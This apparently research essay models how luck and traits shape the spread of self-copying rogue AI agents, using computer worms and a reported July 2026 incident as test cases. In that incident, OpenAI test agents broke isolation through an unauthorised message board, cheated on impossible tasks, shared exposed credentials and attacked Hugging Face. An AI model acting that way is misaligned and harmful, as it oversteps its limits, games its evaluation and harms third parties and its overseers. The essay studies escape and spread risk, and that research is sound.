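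A temporary collapse can have a lasting effect too. In another example from Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 fell to ten individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size over that period is only about 92. A takedown that left ten rogue agents could make drift important for some time after their numbers recovered.

A population can have different effective sizes for different traits if those traits spread in different ways. An agent's weights pass only to its own copies, but agents could share notes or credentials with agents outside their lineage. If every agent adopted one agent's notes, the effective size for notes would be one, even if the population still contained many different models. Effective size can also exceed the number of individuals, as it did in simulations where people learned mainly from near neighbours, because nobody could influence a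 large part of the population at once.

### Comparing drift with selection

Let s now stand for the proportional advantage of one type over another per generation, so s = 0.02 means that A agents leave 2% more copies than B agents. *Molecular Population Genetics* places the boundary between drift and selection at Nₑs = 1, with drift dominating below it and selection above it. In practice, the change is gradual. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* states that drift dominates when s is far below 1/Nₑ, selection dominates when s is far above it, and both matter when s is close to 1/Nₑ.

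If two types start equally common in a population of constant size, the standard approximation for the chance that the better one eventually takes over is

1/(1 + e^(−Nₑs))

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, A has a 2% advantage, and only 20 agents in each generation are in places from which they can copy themselves. Then Nₑs = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so drift dominates despite the large number of agents. A takes over only 60% of the time, and the less capable type takes over otherwise. One of the two typically disappears within about 30 generations.

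If success is instead as even as in the idealised population, Nₑ is about 1,000, Nₑs is 20, and the chance that B takes over is about two in a billion. Both cases have the same number of agents and the same difference between the types, so the change comes entirely from the inequality of success. With k = 0.1, Nₑs is about 1.8 and A wins 86% of the time.

Observers who knew only that one type had replaced another could not tell which of these situations had occurred. For this reason, *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* warns that a rise in a variant's frequency is not direct evidence of selection, since neutral and even harmful variants sometimes rise too. The problem gets worse when researchers look at many variants at once, because a few are likely to have risen by chance. Someone who surveyed hundreds of rogue lineages and studied only the largest could likewise mistake luck for an intrinsic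 advantage.

Selection also needs time. Smith and colleagues give an approximate formula for how long a new type takes to spread from one individual to the whole population, if it succeeds. With 1,000 agents and a 2% advantage, the formula gives about 360 generations. At one generation a day, that is almost a year, during which defenders could close many of the openings the advantage depended on.

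By these standards, the difference between the two Qwen3.6 models is very large. If each round counts as a generation, s is about 0.18, and drift would dominate only if Nₑ were below about six. But this again assumes that every agent has a server to attack. If one agent in 20 reaches a server, s falls to about 0.01, and drift would dominate if Nₑ were below about 100. A population of 1,000 agents with k = 0.1 would be close to that threshold, so the better model would be favored but not guaranteed to win.

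### Circumstances that copies inherit

These calculations assume that each copy's luck is independent of the others'. Real copies may start on their parent's network or hold its credentials, in which case they will tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose two lineages are of the same type, but the founder of one finds credentials that raise its success rate from 13% to 33%. If it passes them to all its descendants, its lineage grows by a factor of 1.33 per round and the other by 1.13. After 20 rounds the lucky lineage is 28 times as large, as if it had run on the better model. An accident that doubles a lineage once without changing its growth rate gives it a lead of 2 to 1, which the inherited credentials would surpass within five rounds.

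A lineage can keep growing faster than others even if only some of its copies inherit its advantage. Suppose agents on a favourable network succeed 33% of the time, and a share h of their copies stay on that network while the rest land on ordinary machines, where the success rate is 13%. The number of agents on the favourable network grows by a factor of 1 + 0.33h per round, which is faster than the ordinary 1.13 if h is above about 39%. Below that level, the whole lineage eventually grows at the ordinary rate and keeps only its head start. Investigators could therefore learn a good deal from how often copies stay on their parents' networks.

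Bourrat discusses this problem using the term "correlated response", which Godfrey-Smith applies to traits that spread alongside a favoured one. Bourrat extends it to any case in which individuals do better because of something that happens to go along with their type, including a favourable location. Examples are the plants near the river and agents that share a lucky founder's credentials.

Bourrat separates these cases from ordinary drift with two conditions taken from the philosopher Jacob Rosenthal's account of probability. A coin toss meets the first because a tiny change in the throw can turn heads into tails, and the second because about half of the possible throws within any narrow range of speeds give heads. The river case fails both, since moving each plant slightly would not reverse the result, and the result would be different if the two types swapped banks and hillsides. The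 lucky lineage fails in the same way, since moving each of its agents to the next machine would still leave them all with the credentials.

One response is to treat each location as a separate population and compare types only within it. Bourrat thinks this works when locations are clearly divided, hold many individuals and exchange few migrants. It might suit agents on separate company networks. But when a condition varies continuously, like distance from a river, each individual could end up in a population of its own.

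Another response is to look further back, to whatever accident put one type near the river. Across many separate populations, each type would presumably have that luck about equally often. Bourrat doubts that this helps someone studying one population over a few generations, and the doubt seems justified for rogue agents too. If there were only one escape, investigators would have only one outcome of the accident that mattered most, however many agents descended from that escape.

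A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this removes. If the success of agents in a lineage has a correlation of ρ, the average over n of them is only as reliable as an average over

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of just 0.1, a lineage of 1,000 agents is worth about ten independent ones. Ten thousand agents would still be worth only about ten. Luck averages out over independent founders, and counting more of their descendants does little to help.

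The effects of inherited luck can also outlast their cause. If the owner of the credentials changes the password after 20 rounds, both lineages will grow at the same rate from then on, but the first will still be 28 times as large as the second unless its agents needed the account to keep running. Investigators who arrived later would find that one lineage was much larger but had no current advantage to explain it.

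### Takedowns that affect many agents at once

Shared bad luck can make a capable lineage look inferior. Suppose all the A agents run at one cloud provider, which removes 81% of them every ten rounds, while the B agents run elsewhere and suffer no losses. Ten rounds of growth would normally give A a lead of about 5 to 1, and each takedown would cancel that lead. Having a million A agents would not help, because they would all face the same event.

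Smith and colleagues explain that long-run growth in changing conditions depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors. Because this mean is found by multiplying the factors instead of adding them, a single zero ends a lineage, however well it did before. Their example is a plant whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant. If every seed germinated each year, one drought would kill the lineage. In their simulations, the germination rate that gave the fastest long-run growth was higher than the rate that gave a new lineage its best chance of surviving, so the type that grows fastest once established is not always the most likely to become established.

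Whether a shared takedown counts as luck depends on why it affected those agents. If the provider closed for business reasons, the agents were lost because of where they were running, and the result falls under what Bourrat calls broad-sense drift. If security software recognised something in A's weights or agent software, a trait caused the losses and the result is selection against A, though the fall in numbers could be the same in both cases.

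Takedowns can also favour one trait over another. Suppose a fast type makes 0.4 copies a day and each of its agents has a 20% daily risk of removal, while a slow type has half those rates. Agents of both types average two copies in a lifetime, but Smith and colleagues show that growth over time depends on the copying rate minus the removal rate, which is 0.2 a day for the fast type and 0.1 for the slow one. If a large takedown leaves plenty of space, 20 days of regrowth would multiply the fast type's numbers by about 55 and the slow type's by about seven. The takedown is a matter of luck for the agents it removes, but it gives the fast type an opportunity to outgrow the slow one that it would not have in a full population.

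How defenders distribute their effort also affects whether a small lineage survives. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues find that fully stopping some individuals ends outbreaks more often than partly restraining everyone, if both measures reduce average transmission equally. For example, the number of copies each agent makes might follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5. If defenders cut every agent's expected number of copies by a fifth, a lineage with one founder survives 31% of the time. If they instead remove a fifth of agents before those agents make any copies, it survives 25% of the time.

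### Conditions that favour luck or traits

The conditions in the table can work against one another. For example, a large difference between types can overcome a small effective population size, and an inherited advantage can outweigh a modest difference in skill even in a very large population.

| Condition | Luck has more influence when | Traits have more influence when |
|---|---|---|
| Independent founders | Each type has one or a few | Each type has dozens or more |
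| Inequality within a type | A few agents make most of the copies | Agents make similar numbers of copies |
| Effective size and advantage | Nₑs is well below 1 | Nₑs is well above 1 |
| Time | Only a few generations have passed | Many generations have passed in stable conditions |
| Limited openings | They fill early and the occupants stay | Agents regularly lose them and others compete for them |
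| Parents' networks and credentials | Most copies keep them | Copies disperse or the credentials soon stop working |
| Takedowns | They remove whole lineages because of where those lineages run | They affect agents separately, or remove some types more often because of what they are like |

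## Checking the method on computer worms and the Hugging Face incident

Computer worms are the closest thing to a population of rogue AI agents that researchers have been able to count. Copies of a worm normally carry the same code, so any difference in their success must come from where they landed or from chance. Versions of a worm can differ in their code, so researchers can compare different versions as well as identical copies.

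### Code Red and the fixed seed

On 12 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began infecting web servers that ran unpatched Microsoft software. Each copy used a random number generator to produce a list of internet addresses, then tried them in order. In the first version the generator always started from the same seed, so every copy produced the same list. CAIDA, an internet-measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, explains that this version spread slowly because each newly infected machine began by trying addresses that earlier copies had already tried.

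A second version appeared on 19 July. It was identical except that its seed varied, so each copy searched a different list. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at its peak. CAIDA gives no total for the first version, so the exact difference in infections is unknown.

The two versions spread in unusually similar circumstances. Both exploited the same flaw in the same software, and their release dates mostly favoured the first version. It had a week to spread before a date check built into both versions stopped them from infecting new machines, while the second had only 14 hours. Swapping the release dates would not have made the first version succeed, but swapping the seeds would have. By Godfrey-Smith's test, the difference in success therefore came from an intrinsic property, the seed.

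The difference between a fixed and a varying seed was also tiny, which makes Code Red a good example of low Ci, Bourrat's term for cases in which small intrinsic differences have large effects. A thousand infected machines that each try 10,000 addresses would reach only 10,000 different addresses in total with a fixed seed, but nearly 10 million with varying seeds.

Testing a single copy would not have revealed this defect. A lone copy of the first version searches as well as a lone copy of the second, and falls behind only when other copies have already worked through its list. AI agents with the same weights could have a similar weakness if they all tend to try the same things in the same order, and experiments that run one agent at a time would not detect it.

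The seed also involves both a trait and a circumstance. The second version's code gave each copy a different seed, and this trait explains why that version did better. Each copy got its particular seed by chance, a circumstance that helps explain why some copies of the second version found more victims than others.

An unrelated worm called CodeRedII followed on 4 August. Seven times out of eight, it tried an address that began with the same numbers as its own, because machines on the same network are more likely to run the same software. Its copies therefore tended to start near their parents, and a good location could pass down a lineage. CodeRedII also ran twice as many searches at once on machines set to Chinese as on others, so two identical copies could search at different speeds.

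### Slammer and the supply of vulnerable machines

Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, searched for machines to infect much faster than Code Red did. A Code Red copy waited for machines to answer and tried about six addresses a second, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. A Slammer copy sent itself out as fast as its connection allowed. The number of machines infected with Slammer at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for Code Red.

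Yet *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts Slammer's total at 75,000 to 100,000 machines, less than a third of Code Red's. Slammer was better at finding vulnerable machines but had fewer to find. Which worm counts as more successful depends on the period chosen, since Slammer infected far more machines in its first half-hour but Code Red infected more over a day.

The supply of vulnerable machines is hard to classify as either a trait or a circumstance. A worm's code determines which flaw it exploits, but the number of machines with that flaw depends on how many people installed the software and failed to update it. Comparing the final sizes of Slammer and Code Red would mostly measure the popularity of two Microsoft products and show little about which worm was better at spreading.

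Slammer's copies all had the same code, so the differences among them came from circumstances alone. A copy on a machine with a 1-megabit connection could try 280 addresses a second, while a copy on a 100-megabit connection could try 28,000, which gave it a hundred times as many chances to reproduce.

### The disputed start of the Witty worm

The Witty worm, released in March 2004, attacked security software running on only about 12,000 vulnerable machines. Shannon and Moore found that 61% of infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, each an attempt to infect another machine. The fastest sent 23,500 a second for at least an hour, about 400 times the top of that range. Some of the fastest addresses may have been several machines sharing one connection, but much of the difference in speed must have come from the machines' internet connections.

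Witty's first few seconds are more controversial. Shannon and Moore counted 110 infected machines within ten seconds, and calculated that the chance of a single copy reaching so many so quickly was below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷. They concluded that the worm's author had started it from many machines at once, using either a prepared list of targets or already compromised machines. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reconstructed the spread in more detail and concluded that the worm's author had deliberately targeted a US military base.

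Errata Security (2014) disputes this. Some of the vulnerable products were monitoring devices that inspected traffic sent to any address in a large block. A packet sent to any of those addresses could infect the device, so random searching would reach it almost immediately. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumes that each machine can be reached at only one address.

The blog supports this explanation with leftover data in Witty's packets. The data came from the memory of infected machines, and later copies of the worm passed some of it on, so it served as a marker of shared descent. If the worm's author had started with a hundred machines, their descendants should have carried about a hundred different markers, but Errata Security found two. This is strong evidence against a large prepared list, although Errata Security acknowledges that it lacked the data to prove that the worm's author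 had not forged the markers.

Witty started fast either because its author chose good starting machines or because its first random packets happened to reach devices that monitored huge blocks of addresses. An observer who knew only that it infected 110 machines in ten seconds might wrongly attribute that speed to its code rather than to these circumstances.

Errata Security traced 95% of later infections to one of the two founding machines, even though both ran the same code. Founder luck is nearly enough to explain such a gap. If two lineages start together and grow at the same average rate, every split of their descendants is about equally likely, so one lineage will end up with at least 95% about one time in ten.

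Witty's code did affect its final size. Kumar and colleagues found that a mistake in how the worm used random numbers kept it from generating some addresses, so about 10% of vulnerable machines escaped infection. A mistake in the same part of Code Red's first version limited that worm's spread far more. Knowing that a program has a small defect in its search is therefore not enough to predict how much the defect will affect its spread.

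### Mirai and the problem of timing

Mirai is a harder case because many versions of it spread at overlapping times. It took over poorly protected devices such as cameras and home routers. In autumn 2016 one of its creators published the source code, and other people soon ran modified versions. Some could exploit flaws that the original could not, while others differed little from it.

Their shared ancestry removes many differences between the programs, but it does not separate the effects of code from those of timing. An early version could take devices that nobody else had claimed, while a later one with better code had to compete for devices. A late version could also exploit a new flaw to reach devices that the others could not, in which case its code would matter more than its release date. Operators also differed in how many machines they used to launch their versions and how long they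 kept them running.

A list of the largest Mirai variants therefore cannot show whether they spread so widely because of their traits or because of luck. Investigators would need to know when each variant started, which devices were vulnerable to it at the time, and how many of them it infected. The best comparison would be between variants that differed by one feature and were released together against the same devices, and Code Red came close to this by accident.

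### How a behaviour spread among OpenAI's agents

The records of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 are much more detailed, but they describe a different process. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

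The behaviour spread among agents that OpenAI had launched, and those that joined the attack were not descendants of the agent that began it. The figure of 700 therefore does not measure reproductive success, and S does not strictly apply. We can still use the incident to study how agents with the same weights came to take very different roles, and what happened when one made a lucky find.

About 95% of the attackers ran on a single internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. Some of its training had taken place while agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board. These traits may explain why so many agents were willing to work together, but they cannot explain why one agent running on that model became a coordinator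 and another did not.

Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had interacted with the board and found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of 700 attackers, or 35, then about 29% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% for the internal model. Using the same division of variance as for Palisade's Qwen models, the difference between models accounts for only about 4% of the variation in who joined. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the two models' agents may have differed in their tasks and starting times, so some of that 4% may not be due to the weights.

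### Task, budget and timing

The task an agent received strongly influenced whether it reached the board. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat, and many found the board while looking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Taken at face value, this means that a hard task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one.

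To test whether some models are more inclined to attack than others, it is better to treat the task as a circumstance and hold it constant. OpenAI assigned the tasks, and being given an impossible one did not make an agent more capable. Strictly, though, the task was part of the starting prompt, so two agents with different tasks belong to different types even if they share the same weights.

Two agents with the same task show the effect of budget, which is how much work an agent could do before it had to stop. One, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible and set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task but a much larger remaining budget arrived, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes. The second agent became one of the board's main organisers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that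 it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

Budget also influenced who took the risks. Organisers looked for agents near the end of their budgets and asked them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that the other agents could learn more about how the test was scored. An agent with a large budget had more to lose and more time to direct others.

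When an agent started also mattered. Those that joined the board on its first evening found mostly questions about individual tasks. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that arrived once the attack was under way joined it quickly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All eleven that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, in which case the coordinators lost their influence for a reason unrelated to how well they coordinated.

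Being first did not always help, though. Agents had started another message board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, but far fewer used it. Something similar happened with mailboxes, where individual agents could receive messages. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody left a message. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it caught on. In the earliest clear case of copying, an agent noticed another agent's mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

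An idea's success can be a poor guide to its quality. The first mailbox failed and the second succeeded, even though both inventors tried to solve the same problem, an overcrowded main page, in almost the same way. The second inventor may have explained the idea better or reached agents that needed it more, but the records do not show which. Someone who studied only the surviving mailboxes would not learn that an almost identical one had failed.

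### The agent that found the credentials

Agent 38148c made the most influential finds of the incident. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, hoping to see a restricted dataset. About 26 hours later, 38148c took up the search, probably because another agent had assigned it. It quickly found working credentials that people had left exposed online and immediately posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues describe two credentials, while OpenAI says the agent found 14.

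Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that exposed files on Hugging Face's servers. Two breakthroughs from one agent look like evidence of unusual ability. If each breakthrough had been equally likely to come from any of 1,200 agents, the chance that the same agent made both would have been 1 in 1,200.

But the two finds were not independent. The first gave 38148c a reason to keep working on Hugging Face while most other agents worked on other projects. If only 20 agents were seriously working on Hugging Face by the next morning, and all were equally skilled, 38148c had about a 1 in 20 chance of making the second find too. It also probably had the same weights as most of its peers, so any advantage it had gained by then would have come from its task, budget or experience.

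Finding exposed credentials does not seem to have required rare ability either. According to OpenAI, an agent in an unrelated training run had used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and others found six on 26 May. If 38148c had not found any in July, another agent might well have found some later. Chance and the division of work probably determined which agent found credentials, but had less influence on whether any agent did.

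The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and they expect some errors remain in these reconstructions. The main sequence of events is more certain than the details of any one agent's motives, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them.

### What happens when agents share a lucky find

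Once 38148c had posted its credentials, it no longer had an advantage over other agents, who could use them without having found them. The same happened with the flaw it discovered the next day, after another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active during it. The proportion of these agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

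Worms such as Code Red and Slammer could not share their advantages with unrelated copies. A Slammer copy on a fast connection could not speed up a copy on a slow one, so its good luck benefited only itself and its descendants. Agents can pass on passwords, methods and warnings to agents that are not descended from them. This sharing can make an agent's success independent of its own luck.

How far it does so depends on which agents can use the find. Suppose there are 50 agents of type A and 50 of type B, all equally capable, and each would normally leave one copy. One A agent finds a credential that can pay for 20 extra copies. The table shows the results if the agents with access to the credential split those copies equally.

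| Who can use the credential | Copies left by the finder | Copies left by each other A agent | Copies left by each B agent | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finder | 21 | 1 | 1 | 70 and 50 |
| All A agents | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 70 and 50 |
| All agents | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 60 and 60 |

If the agent that finds the credential keeps it to itself, the difference between types accounts for only 1% of the variance in success, and an investigator would see one very successful agent among 99 ordinary ones. If all the agents share the credential, luck still raises their total success but doesn't affect which type or agent does best.

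Sharing within one type is more misleading. The types are equally capable, but a single accident makes every A agent leave more copies than every B agent. Type then accounts for all of the variance, and an investigator who relied on that figure would conclude that S was very high. Inherited credentials cause the same problem, but sharing can spread an advantage to the whole type before the finder has descendants.

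The OpenAI agents' board was open to agents of either model, and its contents could also benefit models that had no part in creating them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that other agents had left in the shared storage system about a week earlier, and used it to regain administrator access there.

Open sharing can also make traits more important, because when every agent has the same credentials, the remaining differences depend more on how well each agent uses them. In the incident, however, agents still had different tasks and budgets. Sharing reduced inequality among the agents that used the board but created a new gap between them and the thousands that never reached it.

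Sharing also meant that the agents could lose access at the same time. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, several found that credentials they had been relying on no longer worked. Agents that had each found a different way in would have been less likely to lose access together. The members of a population that shares everything may therefore do about equally well, while the success of the population as a whole still depends heavily on luck.

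Rogue agents competing for scarce servers might share less. The OpenAI agents lost little by helping one another, since one agent's passing score did not stop another from passing. The transcripts contain many cases of agents giving help that did not advance their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. But one agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had finished using it, in case a rush of other agents led someone to fix the flaw. Agents would have a stronger reason to keep an opening to themselves if it could hold only a few copies, and the benefit of a lucky find would then stay with the agent that made it.

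## Testing by swapping starting places and rerunning the spread

The Witty worm and the Hugging Face incident each happened only once, which is partly why their causes are still hard to determine. In a single spread, each founder starts in one place, so nobody sees how it would have done elsewhere.

Suppose type A starts beside several open servers and leaves 100 copies, while type B starts on an office network and leaves 10. The gap of 90 copies combines the effects of type, place, and luck, and researchers cannot separate them using that number alone. They then swap the places and rerun the spread. A leaves 30 copies from the office network and B leaves 80 from beside the servers. Over the two runs, A averages 65 copies and B averages 45, a difference of 20 between the types. Starts beside the servers average 90 copies and starts on the office network average 20, a difference of 70 between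 the places. The swap removes the effect of place from the comparison between types because each type has started once in each place. Luck still affects the results, so the researchers would have to repeat both runs many times.

Biologists call such reruns "replaying the tape of life", after a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who believed nobody could carry it out. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two versions, one in which evolution restarts from identical conditions and one in which something small is different at the start. A test on AI agents needs both, because restarting from identical conditions shows how much chance matters, and changing the start shows how much the start matters.

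### Experiments that reran evolution

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues showed how to separate these influences in bacteria. They used 12 populations of *E. coli* that had descended from one ancestor and lived on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. They started three new populations from each, 36 in all, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, divide the results into adaptation, history and chance. Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations. History is the variation between groups with different founders, and chance is the variation among populations with the same founder. The three repeats per founder are essential because with only one, there would be no way to tell whether a difference between two populations came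 from their founders or from chance.

Fitness on maltose was largely repeatable, since 1,000 generations there mostly erased the differences that had built up on glucose. Cell size, which was not under direct selection, depended more on history and chance. Later experiments on yeast and other microbes have found the same contrast between traits under strong selection and those under little or none.

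Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami applied the method to self-copying computer programs in 2004. They found that a population's history mattered more when its new environment resembled the old one. Bundy and colleagues later ran a much larger test. They let ten populations of programs evolve from one ancestor for about 66,000 generations, and took the most common program from each population at an early, a middle and a late point. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600 populations. One environment rewarded 38 new logic functions as well as the 38 that had been rewarded before, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

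Program length depended mainly on history and chance in both environments. Among the populations with the longest history, the founder affected fitness as much as adaptation did when the old functions were still rewarded, but far less when they were not. An experiment with only one new environment would have missed this interaction between founder and environment.

Rare outcomes are another reason to run many repeats. Blount and colleagues report that only one of 12 *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen in more than 65,000 generations. If each population had a one in 12 chance, an experiment with three populations would have missed the ability 77% of the time. They also found that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often differed more in other environments. Equal results from one starting place therefore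 would not show that two types of agent are equally good everywhere.

Unlike bacteria and digital organisms, which mutate, agents normally copy their weights exactly, so most adaptation within a run would have to come from agents changing their notes or software. Tests on agents can still use the same design, with several founders, several environments and repeats of each combination.

### The same songs in separate markets

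A similar experiment with people is useful because success in it led to more success, as it does when each new copy of an agent can make more copies. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They ran two experiments. In each, about 1,400 people chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen, and the rest were divided at random among eight "worlds" of about 700. People in a world could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song, and every song started with zero downloads.

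The independent group's choices measured quality, but only in the sense of what this audience liked when choosing alone. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were also further ahead in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both this inequality and the differences between worlds grew in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity. Quality therefore limited how well or badly a song could do, and within those limits early accidents strongly affected which song won. Someone who saw only one world could easily have mistaken its winner for the best song.

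Groups of 700 would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody. Salganik and colleagues therefore repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, and found that the halves differed less than the worlds did. Researchers testing agents need a similar baseline, which they can get by running the same type of agent from the same starting place many times.

Early luck may also wear off. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, divided the downloads in each of the 16 worlds into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of them, popularity matched quality more closely in the later half. In the first experiment, the correlation between the popularity and quality rankings rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 to between 0.73 and 0.81. Van de Rijt also reanalysed a follow-up in which Salganik and Watts came very close to swapping starting places. Partway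 through, they reversed the download counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on down the list. The reversal favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs that traded counts, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground.

Those experiments ended before the recovery was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with seven choices between two options. False counts initially showed the less popular option with about 93% of previous votes, but the better option overtook it in all seven cases. In another version, people could choose only between options that two earlier participants had picked, and the worse option kept its lead permanently in two of the seven cases.

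Rogue agents might resemble this restricted version more than the open one. A song with many downloads doesn't stop anyone from playing another, but a lineage that keeps most of the suitable servers may permanently prevent a better type from recovering after a bad start. A test has to run long enough to show whether the better type recovers.

### A crossed test for AI agents

In a crossed design, every type of agent starts from every place. A small version might test nine pairings, using three types of agent and three starting places in an isolated simulated network: a machine beside a server with spare GPUs, a machine on an ordinary office network, and a machine on a locked network.

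1. Build many versions of the network with different arrangements of machines, and use each version for all nine pairings.
2. Give every type the same prompt and budget, and start it with no notes or credentials from earlier runs.
3. Release one founder, let it and its copies act for a fixed number of rounds, and count the working copies that run the founder's own weights.
4. Restore the network, choose new random seeds and run another pairing, in random order.

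Using several versions of the network guards against a result that depends on one unusual layout. Using the same prompt throughout matters because wording changed how often models refused in Palisade's tests, and refusals should count as failures here. Running the trials in random order prevents an equipment change partway through from affecting one type more than the others.

Running each founder alone keeps the measurements simple, but it leaves out competition. A second set of runs should release two types together, with A in the better place and B in the worse one, then swap their places. These runs would show whether a type that copies itself quickly can also displace a rival that already occupies the servers.

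The network must also be large enough that agents have to search it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a later music experiment, with only ten songs, in which other people's choices had no detectable effect. It attributes this to participants not needing hints, since they could try every song. Similarly, starting places would probably look unimportant in a network of ten machines, because any competent agent could check every machine. Usable openings should be about as scarce in the simulation as surveys suggest they are on the internet, but those surveys leave wide uncertainty, so researchers should try several levels of scarcity.

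Such a test would deliberately reward agents for spreading, so people outside the team should check its isolation before the first run to avoid an accident like Anthropic's in July 2026.

### How many runs the test needs

A simple measure of success is whether a founder has at least ten working copies at the end of a run. Suppose this happens in 10% of runs for one type and 15% for another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (the significance level). The number of runs needed for each type is

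n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The calculation is:

- First square root: √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) = 0.468
- Second square root: √(0.09 + 0.1275) = 0.466
- Runs per type: (1.96 × 0.468 + 0.84 × 0.466)² / 0.05² ≈ 685

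With three starting places, 685 runs per type works out to about 230 for each pairing of type and starting place, or 2,070 in total. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer runs. Telling a 10% rate from a 30% rate takes about 62 runs per type. Telling apart the two Qwen3.6 models in Palisade's tests, at their measured rates, would take about 66 runs per model, but Palisade had 48 for one and 31 for the other.

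Detecting an interaction, such as A's lead over B being five percentage points larger in one starting place than in another, takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average lead of five points. This is because the estimate combines the errors of four success rates, and results from different places can't be averaged together.

Counting copies can require fewer runs than recording success or failure. The Toronto worm made 20.4 copies per run, give or take 3.2. If 3.2 is the standard deviation, about 40 runs per type would be enough to detect a difference of two copies. But that worm spread through a network full of vulnerable machines. If most founders left no copies and a few left hundreds, the average would be much less reliable, and counting copies could require just as many runs.

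In all these calculations, a run means a separate spread on a freshly restored network. Releasing 685 agents of each type into one network would save money, but their results would not be independent, because the agents would compete for the same servers, face the same takedowns and perhaps share credentials.

Suppose researchers release 20 founders of one type in each run, and the results of founders in the same run have a correlation of 0.1. The number of founders needed per type then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, from 685 to about 1,990. That takes about 100 runs per type, instead of the 35 that would be enough if the results were independent.

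### Reading the results

The table shows invented results from 230 runs of each pairing. Each figure is the share of runs in which the founder had at least ten working copies at the end.

| Type | Beside a GPU server | Office network | Locked network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 34% | 6% | 34% |
| B | 58% | 12% | 5% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 19% | 5% | 28% |

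If only traits mattered, A would have a similar lead in every column. If only starting places mattered, the three rows would be alike and the columns would differ. If the effect of traits depended on the starting place, A's lead would grow, shrink or reverse from one column to another. If success were pure chance, all nine figures would be close to 28%, although some runs would still produce many copies and others none.

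The largest differences are between columns, so the starting place matters a great deal. Type matters mainly on the office network, where A succeeds about three times as often as B or C. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance with 230 runs of each. Beside the GPU server, A's lead over B is only four points, and two equally good types would show a gap at least that large almost four times in ten. Skill at searching plausibly helps when there is something to find and no GPU server nearby. On the locked network, even A rarely gets out.

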